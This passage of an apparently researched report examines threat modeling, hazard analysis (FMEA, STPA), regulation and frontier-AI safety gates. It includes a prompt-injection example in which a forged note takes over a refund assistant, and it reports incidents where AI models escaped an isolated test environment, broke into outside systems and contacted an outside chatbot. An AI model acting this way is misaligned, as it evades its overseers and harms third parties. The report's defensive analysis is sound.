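In red teaming, people attack a system to see what they can make it do. A good red team would probably find the fake manager's note on the first day. It would be unlikely to notice the wrong return period, which involves no attacker, and it couldn't catch that error if the employee typed 30 after the exercise ended.

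Red teaming often comes too late to change a design. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. Eleven reported that it starts after the software is complete, and four mentioned cases where it started just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive changes and a delay. One tester's boss had hinted by the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win. Another team got into the system behind a weather prediction product and paused its sensors. Its leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop, and the defenders had no way to fix the weakness.

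Testers can also look for a very narrow set of problems. An outside expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat any. This could show that the list works, but it would miss any harm that involves none of the terms. Few of the testers used research on actual users, and the testers gave vague answers when Ren and colleagues asked whom they were protecting.

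Several interviewees were university researchers, and practices in China may differ from those elsewhere. But teams in the Netherlands also started late, asking for a threat model two weeks before a deadline.

### Internal review

Four of the six companies that Rismani and colleagues studied had a formal ethics review team or program. Reviewers read a product team's documents, ask what the product is for and how the team evaluated it, and recommend changes. Their advantage is that they have seen many products. A reviewer who has dealt with other automated refusals might ask how a customer can reach a person, which could expose the problem with complaints.

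But reviewers depend on what the product team tells them. A research scientist said it is very difficult to get people "to write down a model of the entire system". Security staff have the same problem when diagrams are outdated or missing. A hazard analyst would have it too, but an STPA includes drawing the missing model, so the gap would at least become obvious.

### First reactions to FMEA and STPA

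In the second half of each interview, Rismani and colleagues introduced FMEA using a car tire as the example, and STPA using a new surgical technique. Each introduction took about five minutes and was followed by ten minutes of discussion. The practitioners then considered how they would apply the method to a machine learning system they had assessed before.

They liked the structure of both FMEA and STPA. A few noticed that FMEA resembled exercises they already did. Several appreciated that STPA starts with what people stand to lose, and one liked "the quadrant logic" of its four forms of unsafe action. They wanted to use such methods earlier in development, before the point when they usually get involved.

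The practitioners also weren't sure how to divide a large model into functions, or how to analyze a language model that has no single intended use. The second problem is smaller for a product like the refund assistant, which has a specific use. A product manager thought the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person and change what they reward. The practitioners expected STPA to take more training than FMEA, and they wanted concrete evidence that it works before trying it.

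The favorable reactions are weak evidence that teams would use either method, because it is easy to like a method after five minutes and without having to do the work. The participants had also chosen careers in assessing social and ethical risks. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers, and only two engineers, so the people whose time a hazard analysis would take up were almost absent. The doubts deserve more weight because they come from people who had good reason to welcome a better method.

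### Launches, voluntary reviews and unclear responsibility

Product teams earn credit for launching products. A research scientist imagined a product team responding to a request for an assessment by saying that it's nice, but it "doesn't align with how I'm being measured". Reviews can also delay a launch, and some changes reviewers recommend take months or even years.

This also happens outside the six companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns in AI. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development.

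Where review is voluntary, as it was for some of the practitioners, a company's review team reviews only the products whose teams choose to take part. The Dutch security staff faced the same problem when they waited for teams to request a session.

It is often unclear who should do the work. One product manager described a dataset that several products use for attack tests. Somebody ought to check that it represents those products' users, but this could be the job of the researchers who made it or the product managers who rely on it. The people who assess a component may also lack the authority to change it. A program manager described teams that try to decide on their own what is fair enough and worry, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?"

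According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), AI developers also often leave security to the language model, through ambiguous prompts, or to users who can't fully judge the risks. For example, if the shop told the assistant to ignore suspicious notes and did nothing more, nobody at the shop would be responsible for stopping the attack.

When the shop rents a model, the developer doesn't know the shop's return policy, and the shop can't see how the developer trained the model. Each could reasonably expect the other to have checked how the model handles a forged approval.

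### Time and fear of blame

The practitioners also complained about a lack of time. A research manager described having a month to put together a dataset for attack tests, with little time to think about the biases of the people choosing the examples. Other interviewees didn't have time to read as much about known harms as they wanted.

But a month is much longer than the 10 to 12 hours that each FMEA or STPA took in the later study of image generators, so time can't be the whole reason teams build datasets instead of analyzing hazards. Teams probably also build datasets because they can show their managers the resulting score, whereas a list of hazards mostly creates more work.

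Speed also matters because AI products keep changing. One of Martelaro's interviewees said as soon as you finish reviewing the existing work, you have to start again. Others thought existing methods were too meticulous for such fast, iterative development. Agile software teams have the same complaint about threat modeling. The tools don't help much. Teams tracked hazards in spreadsheets, which somebody has to update by hand, and one company knew of specialized software but wouldn't pay for it.

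According to the interviewees, formal hazard analysis happens mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Companies elsewhere often skip it, and some have avoided looking for hazards so that nobody could blame them for knowing. For example, if the shop writes down that an employee could type the wrong return period, does nothing, and then refuses thousands of valid claims, the document shows that it foresaw a mistake it could otherwise have called unforeseeable.

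Martelaro and colleagues may have met the same caution. They approached 37 people, many of whom they knew, and got eight interviews. Two people asked to see the questions in advance to get approval. The researchers suspect that people worried about liability, though some may just have been busy.

One company tried to encourage employees to report hazards by paying them a bonus if a failure they had warned about went on to happen. The company was right to want to hear about hazards, but this is a strange way to reward people, because an employee whose warning leads to a fix in time gets nothing.

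### Threat modeling methods made for AI

A team could also use a threat modeling method designed for AI. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three such methods to the market-report system. The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats to the data, the model, its environment and the development process. ADMIn groups attacks by whether they target the dataset, the model or the input. ThreatFinderAI comes with software that suggests threats from public catalogs.

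The researchers examined four processes that involve generative AI and compared the results with OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models. Of the nine risks that applied to this system, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered the same four: prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information, poisoned data or models, and excessive use of computing resources. The AI-as-a-Service framework covered all of these except prompt injection.

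None of the methods covered the other five:

- weaknesses in models and other components from outside suppliers
- using the model's output without checking it
- excessive agency, meaning that the model can do more than it should
- leaks of the model's instructions
- false or misleading answers

For the refund assistant, excessive agency is a serious omission. A team might learn from ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI that a customer can take control of the assistant through an email, but never discuss whether the assistant should be able to issue refunds without a person's approval, which determines how much a successful attack costs. In an STPA, "issue refund" is a control action, so the analyst has to consider when it would be unsafe.

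The comparison covers one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which risks. A more experienced analyst might also have thought of the missing risks without using a method.

Seven of the system's developers then rated the methods on seven points, such as usefulness and effort. ThreatFinderAI came first on every point. All three methods got their lowest scores for finding problems that arise between people and the system, such as staff trusting its output too much. Since the developers hadn't used the methods, their scores for effort are guesses. They also wanted templates, short training and a link to their tickets, and these answers are more reliable because they know their own routines. Developers of ordinary software might well ask for the same things.

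### Whether developers know the risks

Early studies found that many machine learning developers didn't think about attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of them. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations and found that most machine learning engineers lacked the skills to secure their systems. Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 practitioners and found little awareness of security and privacy threats, because getting the system to work came first.

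Awareness has grown since then, but developers don't agree on what matters most. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*, interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe in the summer of 2024 and asked them to rank five kinds of privacy risk by urgency. The developers gave 23 different rankings, about as many as you'd expect if all 25 had chosen at random from the 120 possible orders.

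Some disagreement about how to rank the risks is reasonable, since the developers work on different systems. But many explained their ranking with rules of thumb, such as ranking a risk higher because of a recent incident or lower because it takes skill to exploit. A team without a structured analysis may therefore spend its time on whichever risk its most persuasive member has in mind.

The developers knew of many ways to protect privacy but used few beyond common ones such as anonymization. More advanced techniques seemed to them too slow, too expensive or too damaging to the model's performance. Klymenko and colleagues report that 14 of the 25 wanted clearer rules, standards or guidelines and 11 wanted better tools. Only two mentioned privacy threat modeling.

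Security training might make developers more concerned about attacks, but the evidence is very weak. In a survey of 12 professionals, Kakkad and colleagues found a statistically significant link between a background in security and concern about attacks on machine learning, but none for a background in machine learning. The two measures of security background had *p*-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and the two for machine learning had 0.056 and 0.101, a small gap with so few people. The researchers also recruited partly at a cybersecurity conference.

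The larger review, by Deng and colleagues, is more encouraging about practice. It reports that developers in early studies discovered bias by chance or discussed it informally, while many studies since 2023 describe regular fairness tests and staff whose job is to run them. So companies can adopt a new kind of check within a few years. Fairness tests may have spread more easily than hazard analysis because free software can run them and they produce numbers.

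Having the software doesn't ensure that people use it well. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that practitioners lack the necessary expertise. In one, many practitioners applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing which ones suited their product. Most of the evidence comes from people describing their own work to researchers. The review counts 106 studies that used interviews and only two that ran controlled experiments.

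### The obstacles compared

In the table, "alike" means that studies report an obstacle in much the same form for ordinary software teams and machine learning teams. "Unknown" means that the evidence for one of the two groups is missing or too limited to compare.

| Obstacle | Ordinary software | Machine learning | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | Even short sessions take up much of a two-week cycle | Teams have a month to build a test dataset, and formal methods don't fit the schedule | Alike |
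| New features come first | Product owners put off fixing threats | Teams earn credit for launches, and reviews can delay them | Alike |
| Voluntary analysis | Teams have to ask for a session | Some companies let teams choose whether to have a review | Alike |
| Lack of expertise | There are too few facilitators | Most studies report too little expertise, and few people know STPA | Alike |
| Unclear responsibility | A fix may be another team's job | Datasets and models come from other teams or companies | Alike |
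| No clear stopping point | Teams have no definition of done | Teams struggle to define a good result, and the product keeps changing | Alike |
| Describing the system | Diagrams are out of date, but somebody can read the code | Nobody can say which part of a large model performs which function | Different |
| Getting from a finding to a fix | A threat usually belongs to one element of the diagram | A bad score can have many causes, and 17 of 19 product builders had trouble acting on results | Different |
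| Fear of blame | The studies of threat modeling don't report it | Some organizations avoid looking for hazards | Unknown |
| Analyzing only once | Most teams don't repeat the analysis | No study here follows a team that has adopted FMEA or STPA | Unknown |

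## Legal duties and release gates

A product owner can put off threat modeling or hazard analysis as long as the product can launch without it. A law can remove that option, and so can a company's release gate, which blocks release until someone has done a specified analysis and someone with authority has accepted it. Practitioners disagree about whether requiring the analysis helps.

The Dutch security staff mostly oppose making threat modeling mandatory. One of them told Verreydt and colleagues that when a company forces people to do it, they lose enthusiasm and stop seeing the point. The interviews also include a prediction that teams facing compliance requirements "will just not write stuff down anymore". Hazard analysis seems to follow the opposite pattern, since Martelaro and colleagues found it mainly in regulated industries.

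Neither side has strong evidence. The Dutch organizations rarely required threat modeling, so the warning about missing records is mostly a forecast. Some required it for critical applications, but the study doesn't compare those analyses with voluntary ones. The pattern across industries may partly reflect how dangerous the products are, since an aircraft maker has good reason to look for hazards even if no law requires it.

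The two sides also address different effects of a rule. It can affect whether a team does an analysis, how good the analysis is, and whether the team changes the design because of it. The Dutch staff worry about quality, while the pattern across industries concerns only whether the analysis happens.

Making hazard analysis compulsory can greatly increase the number of analyses while barely improving safety. Suppose, as an invented example, that one team in ten does an analysis voluntarily, finds 40 percent of its system's serious hazards and fixes 80 percent of those. If every system has the same number of serious hazards, the company removes 3.2 percent of the total. The company then makes the analysis compulsory, and nine teams in ten do one, but they find 20 percent of their systems' serious hazards and fix 20 percent of those. The company now removes 3.6 percent of the total, with nine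 times as many analyses. If the reluctant teams fixed 80 percent of what they found, as the volunteers did, the company would remove 14.4 percent.

### Rules for medical devices, vehicles and other products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Since March 2023, a section of federal law known as 524B has required makers of connected devices to have processes that give reasonable assurance of security. They also need a list of the device's software components and a plan for handling flaws found after sale.

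The statute doesn't mention threat modeling, but the FDA recommends it in guidance it updated in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the recommendations are non-binding, though security researchers describe threat modeling as a requirement. The difference is probably small in practice, because a company that leaves out the threat model has to convince the reviewer some other way.

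Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) add in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down* that no regulator's guidelines prescribe a particular method. The duty also depends on the device. An insulin pump goes through a security review, but face masks and syringes, which contain no software, don't.

Carmakers have less freedom. ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, sets out the steps of an analysis:

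1. List the assets worth protecting.
2. Describe scenarios in which someone attacks them.
3. Rate the harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy.
4. Work out the path an attacker would take.
5. Rate how feasible that path is.
6. Combine the harm and the feasibility into a level of risk.
7. Decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

For an app that updates a car's software, one scenario might be a false update that disables the brakes. The harm would be severe, but an attacker would first have to steal the key the carmaker uses to sign updates. The team might then decide to keep that key on a separate device. Engineers can find such scenarios with STRIDE, attack trees or any other method that suits them.

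The standard is voluntary. But the EU, Japan and others apply UN Regulation 155, which requires an authority to approve a manufacturer's security management before approving a new type of vehicle. Manufacturers commonly follow the standard to prepare for this approval.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software sold in the EU, from smart locks to accounting programs. Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks, use the assessment from planning through maintenance, and keep it in the product's technical file. They also may not put a product on sale with a known exploitable vulnerability. Because that rule covers only known vulnerabilities, it gives companies some reason not to look for them, though the duty to assess risks works against that.

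For most products, makers judge their own compliance. Under the EU's 2024 timetable, the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on September 11, 2026, and the main duties begin on December 11, 2027. Nobody can yet measure what the assessments change. The refund assistant would probably fall outside the Act because the shop runs it for itself and doesn't sell it.

### Evidence from regulated industries

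Medical devices offer the closest look at required threat modeling. Between January 2022 and July 2023, Thompson and colleagues interviewed 12 security experts who work for or with device makers. The experts wouldn't share real designs, so each analyzed two of three mock devices: an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer. The researchers based these on real devices with known vulnerabilities.

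The experts moved around the diagram as ideas came to them rather than working through a list of threats. They sometimes began with a defense or a danger to the patient instead of an attack. They relied heavily on personal experience, especially when choosing defenses. They also followed use cases, tracing how someone would use the device (a patient changing a dose, for example) and looking for problems along the way.

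This is ad hoc threat modeling by specialists in an industry where regulators expect a threat model. The rule seems to get the analysis done without making it structured. But these specialists were brainstorming in an interview, and the files their companies send to regulators may be more systematic. Thompson and colleagues also say their study can't test how effective the experts' approach is. Experts working from intuition may find more threats than beginners using a structured method.

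The quality of a threat model probably affects the security of the finished product. Thompson and colleagues summarize an experiment by Fulton and colleagues, in which 14 student teams designed a secure hub for internet-connected devices. Teams with more thorough designs and threat models wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. Careful students may be better at both threat modeling and coding, so this doesn't show that the threat models caused the difference. But it suggests that a regulator would learn more from reading a threat model than from checking that one exists.

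Requiring a particular method might not solve the problem. In another experiment that Thompson and colleagues cite, Shull and colleagues assigned practitioners and novices one of three methods, but people using the same method still produced very different results.

The device experts also weren't sure how to fit patient safety, which they considered critical, into methods built for security. Tufts University's *The Devil is in the Detail* likewise reports that many device developers need help using threat models in their usual hazard analysis. Suppose an attacker raises the dose on an insulin pump tenfold, or a nurse does so by misplacing a decimal point. In either case, the pump should refuse the dose. If one team writes the threat model and another writes the hazard analysis, each may assume the other has dealt with the risk of an overdose.

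The evidence on vehicles comes from interviews that Jamil and colleagues published in March 2021, a few months before ISO/SAE 21434 came out. Five of their 11 experts worked for companies that build vehicles or equipment. Some of the 11 admitted to making token updates, which a release gate can easily produce if it requires an updated document and nobody examines what changed.

A required safety analysis can be done badly and leave the design no safer. In 2006, a British military Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had finished the aircraft's safety case, which the Ministry of Defence required, the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger and had left many of the hazards it did identify unresolved. People had assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe, and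 the work became a matter of ticking boxes.

One accident doesn't show that such rules usually fail. Finding out would require comparing designs from before and after a rule took effect, which none of these studies does. The 2023 change in US law would allow such a comparison, for example of the flaws that researchers later find in devices from before and after the change.

More readers might also improve the analysis. *Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025) points out that medical device makers already prepare threat models for US regulators, which is most of the work needed to publish them. If they did publish them, a hospital could compare devices before buying one and later check whether its network matches what the maker assumed. For example, it could notice that it had connected a pump to a network the maker expected to be isolated. A maker that expects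 customers to read its threat model also has more reason to get it right, though it may leave out anything embarrassing.

### Duties on frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, now have comparable duties in the EU and California. The EU's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Under the Act's timetable, this duty began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce it began a year later. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a developer can comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a developer that doesn't follow the Code has to show compliance another way.

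In the Code's identification step, a developer uses what it knows about its model and similar ones to list the risks the model could pose, then picks out those that are systemic. The list always includes four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model.

For each risk, the developer then writes scenarios of how it might happen. For example, a criminal group might use the model to find and exploit flaws in hospital software. The developer uses the scenarios to model how the harm would unfold, decide what to test, estimate the risk and determine whether it is acceptable.

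The Code lets developers choose how to find risks and write scenarios, so a developer could use STPA or ask some experts in a meeting. But for the later modeling step, it calls for methods that are at least state of the art, so a regulator could argue that a meeting isn't enough. Whether that argument would succeed depends on what counts as state of the art in a field where hardly anyone uses a formal method.

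California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to publish a report when they release a new model. The law does not specify which method they must use or what level of safety they must reach.

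SB 53 therefore mostly requires a developer to keep its own promises. The more precise a company's framework is, the more easily the company can break the law by missing a step. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws were starting to rely on these frameworks and examines what they commit each company to do. It assesses 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria, which are adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and include how a company identifies risks.

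The laws have also led companies to write separate documents for regulators. According to the website TensorFeed, OpenAI and Anthropic each keep one alongside a voluntary safety policy. TensorFeed considers this good news for now, because a company can't quietly abandon a practice that the law covers. But SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

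The table compares the five sets of rules.

| Rules | Method | Document | Result | Who accepts it before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for connected devices | None required, threat modeling recommended | Security part of the application | Reasonable assurance of security | The FDA |
| ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | Fixed steps, free choice of technique | Record of the analysis | Approval to sell the vehicle type | An approval authority |
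| Cyber Resilience Act | None required | Risk assessment in the technical file | No known exploitable vulnerabilities at sale | Usually the maker |
| EU Code of Practice | Fixed steps, free choice of technique | Safety framework and model report | Risks that the developer finds acceptable | The developer |
| SB 53 | None required | Published framework and release report | The developer follows its own framework | The developer |

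The AI rules are weakest in the last column. An FDA reviewer can delay a device until its maker answers questions about it. A frontier developer in Europe has to send its report to the authorities, and one in California has to publish it. Neither developer needs permission to release the model, though the authorities can act afterwards.

None of the AI duties applies to the shop, because it only uses a model that somebody else built. The harm from its refund assistant would also fall far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If each wrongly refused claim costs a customer $50, the assistant would have to refuse 20 million valid claims to cause $1 billion in damage, which would take about 167 years at 10,000 claims a month.

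### OpenAI's gates

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one document would explain how the company meets both the California law and the European Code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets three tiers of model capability for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The company has no such tiers yet for harmful manipulation.

If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't release the model until it has added safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes down why and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. Most threat modeling teams lack this useful habit. The refund assistant's developers, for instance, could record that their checks assume refunds go only to the original card, which would warn anyone who later wants to allow bank transfers. EU rules also require OpenAI to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable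 models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

OpenAI's older, voluntary gates come from its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI can't release a model with a High level of a dangerous ability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

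In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed at that level. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, 2026, extends the gates to a model's whole life. A model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, then to the public. Before each move, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. A news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains what changes between stages. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because its training is unfinished and it can't be relied on to behave well. Staff use is much more dangerous, since the model can then reach the internet, the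 company's source code and its internal messages. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easy it is to monitor.

The gate between research and staff use matters because models can cause harm before release. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No release decision was involved, so a gate only before public release would not have prevented the break-in.

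In a second incident, on September 20, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job kept running for two and a half hours. An analyst using STPA might classify "stop the job" as a control action that came too late. OpenAI has since built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a command. This does little if people take two hours to decide, so it matters more that jobs now stop automatically when the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

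OpenAI found these weaknesses through incidents. An STPA might have revealed the late stop beforehand, since bad timing is one of its four prompts, though this is easy to say in hindsight.

OpenAI also wants safety cases, which are documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) says structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", which means OpenAI doesn't yet expect its documents to be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

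卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review process. After a team writes its safety case, another team member looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run also answers for the safety case in performance reviews. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

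These rules address several problems that defeat threat modeling elsewhere. A dissenting report makes it harder to treat the analysis as a formality. A veto gives the decision to someone who can enforce it, whereas a product owner can ignore a report's recommendation. Performance reviews change what the responsible leader gains from safety work. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when they were described, so it is too early to know whether anyone will use the veto when a run is expensive and a competitor is ahead.

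Gates also cost money. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that safety monitoring will increase computing overhead by 20 percent during development, and predicts that customers will wait longer for new releases. The pauses are better evidence of the company's commitment than any framework, though they came after serious incidents, when pressure to act was high.

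The people with a veto all work for OpenAI and stand to lose from a delay. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a partial solution, in which four outside organizations examine the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. They can discover that a safeguard doesn't work, but OpenAI still decides whether to go ahead.

### Whether the frameworks name a method

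All of these gates depend on a list of things that could go wrong. A developer that overlooks a hazard will not test for it or mention it in a safety case, and the model can still pass every review.

In September 2025, Mylius found that none of the frontier developers described a systematic method for identifying hazards. Their frameworks mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasts. OpenAI's newer document is hardly more specific. It refers to "a variety of structured processes" that draw on the company's own research and on advice from academics, other experts, industry bodies and governments. Its section on identifying risks does not name STPA, FMEA or any other hazard analysis method.

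A company might use a method without naming it in public, and naming one wouldn't prove that people use it well. But if the company describes its search only as "structured", an outsider can't check it, and neither can a regulator who sees only the framework.

OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases have a similar gap. As 卜 presents them, the technical part covers three safeguards: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it and monitoring it. An analysis that started from the losses instead might lead to a safeguard that isn't on the list.

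In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from safety engineering and law, make the broader criticism that safety cases for frontier AI have borrowed the name from older industries without much of the practice. British regulators introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. Since then, engineers have come to treat a safety case as a record that begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use.

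In most proposals for frontier AI, the developer instead waits until the model is finished, tests it, finds no unacceptable behavior and argues that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. At the shop, an error-free run on old emails would correspond to the test flight, and the refund service's payment checks would be one of the design decisions.

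They also object to how developers choose hazards. Safety engineers describe the system and its setting, identify hazards, and only then judge how serious each one is. Frontier safety cases usually begin with a dangerous ability and consider only catastrophes. One influential proposal, by Clymer and colleagues, sets the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a slightly wrong goal learned by a model becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides. In an ordinary hazard analysis, the team would list the flaw immediately with a low severity and reconsider the score if the model were given a more powerful job.

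They warn that without proper hazard identification, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. The Nimrod's safety case fits this description.

Part of the criticism has since become less accurate. OpenAI now wants safety cases before and during training, much earlier than in the proposals that Feakins and colleagues reviewed. Developers also have a practical reason to concentrate on catastrophes, since a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to list every harm, and the laws encourage the same focus. But someone still has to look for smaller harms, such as wrongly refused refunds. If the model's developer leaves these out and the shop using the model has no duty to look for them, quite possibly nobody will.

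Others doubt that safety cases are worth having. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks they make people reason worse and would rather developers focused on collecting evidence. He has a point, because a team whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to notice evidence that it is. The dissenting report is meant to correct for this, and how well it does depends on how much time and access its writer gets.

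The critics haven't shown that established methods would find hazards the developers have missed. In their worked example, Feakins and colleagues build an argument around two dangers that AI researchers had already described: a model that hides its real aims, and help with making weapons. Mylius found new causes of harm in a demonstration of STPA, but took the 18 hazards from a threat model that was assumed to exist already. Both examples start after the hazards have been chosen, and the frontier frameworks are vague about how to choose them.

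## Analyses written by language models

A team needs about 14 hours to answer the 166 STRIDE questions about the market-report system. A program can send the same questions to a language model one at a time and repeat this after every change to the system. That could remove much of the tedium and some of the need for a facilitator. It would not give anyone the authority to delay a launch or get another team to fix its service.

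The time saved depends on how long people take to check the answers. One person reading 166 answers at a minute each needs less than three hours, compared with 83 hours of work for six people in meetings. But a minute is enough only if bad answers are easy to spot.

### How the tools work

Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PriMod4AI*, describe a tool that looks for privacy threats in AI systems. It works in four steps:

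1. Turn the data flow diagram into text, with a short record for each flow of where the data come from, where they go and how sensitive they are.
2. Search catalogs of known threats for the seven passages closest in meaning to that record.
3. Give the record and the passages to a language model and ask which threats apply.
4. Save each threat with a reason, a category and the catalog it came from.

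With a security catalog, the same procedure would probably find the fake manager's note, because prompt injection is a well-known attack. But it could easily miss a fraud that combines two flows, since each request to the model covers only one flow.

*ThreatForest* describes an Amazon tool that starts from code instead of a diagram. One model reads the code repository and writes a description of the system. Other models propose threats, draw an attack tree for each and suggest mitigations. The tool pauses three times so that a person can correct the description, answer questions about the system, and remove or reorder threats. Starting from code avoids the problem of outdated diagrams, but it also means the tool can't help the team fix the design before they write the code.

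The STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* leaves less of the analysis to the model. Ordinary code creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and form of unsafe action, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The refund assistant's two control actions would produce eight slots. However, the model also draws the control structure. If it leaves out the employee who writes the assistant's instructions, the code creates only four of those slots, and the analysis still looks complete.

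### Threats found, missed and wrong

The best result comes from Adamov and colleagues, who tested their own tool, ThreMoLIA, alongside Microsoft's. Using GPT-5, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 known flaws, including all ten in the bank's AI support feature, while Microsoft's tool covered 39.

More documentation did not always help. ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the bank's 63 flaws with only the diagram, 54 with some added documentation, and 52 with more. The two runs with added documentation covered 58 between them, and the total of 65 uses that combined result. The researchers did not count irrelevant threats, so a tool could score well by producing a very long list. Both applications are public training targets, so the researchers renamed them to make the model less likely to recall their flaws.

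*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts on two systems that use biometric login. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly, especially on the threats that experts find. At the shop, such a tool might find the forged sender line and miss the blocked bookkeeping entry.

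Software matched the threats by similarity of meaning, so it may have missed some matches that people would have accepted. Newer models may also do better, although how the tools prompted their models mattered about as much as the models' reasoning ability.

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models on sorting threats to 5G networks into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to make them reliable. Misclassifying a threat matters less than missing it, because a team can still fix a threat it has misclassified, as the Ministry of Justice team did.

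Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, argue that a threat description can be correct but useless, and that a good one identifies the design flaw and a fix, explains why the threat matters, and fits the particular system. One tool they tried listed logging all login attempts as a threat, although it is a defense. For the shop, "the assistant accepts the sender line as proof of identity" tells the developers what to change, whereas "an attacker may impersonate a customer" would be true of almost any shop.

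Amazon's tool produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application on seven sample applications. A panel of language models, with some expert review, gave its threats, attack trees and mitigations average scores between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1. The panel accepted only 29 percent of the links the tool made between attack steps and known attack techniques. A single request to the same model got 63 percent of these links right and matched or beat the tool on the quality of individual items, but covered less.

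The extra coverage gives people more to read. Reading 240 steps at a minute each takes four hours. No good figure exists for the time these tools save overall, and Adamov and colleagues leave the study of analysts' time and effort to future research.

### Evidence on hazard analyses

The evidence on hazard analysis is older. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, summarizes several tests:

- Diemert and Weber (2023) found useful information in 64 percent of a model's responses.
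- Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) found that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA needed correction by an expert.
- *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2025) tested four models on HAZOP, a method from the process industries that asks how each part of a plant could deviate from its design. Between 19 and 37 percent of the scenarios were valid.
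- Collier and colleagues (2025) found models adequate at thinking of hazards but poor at putting numbers on the risks.

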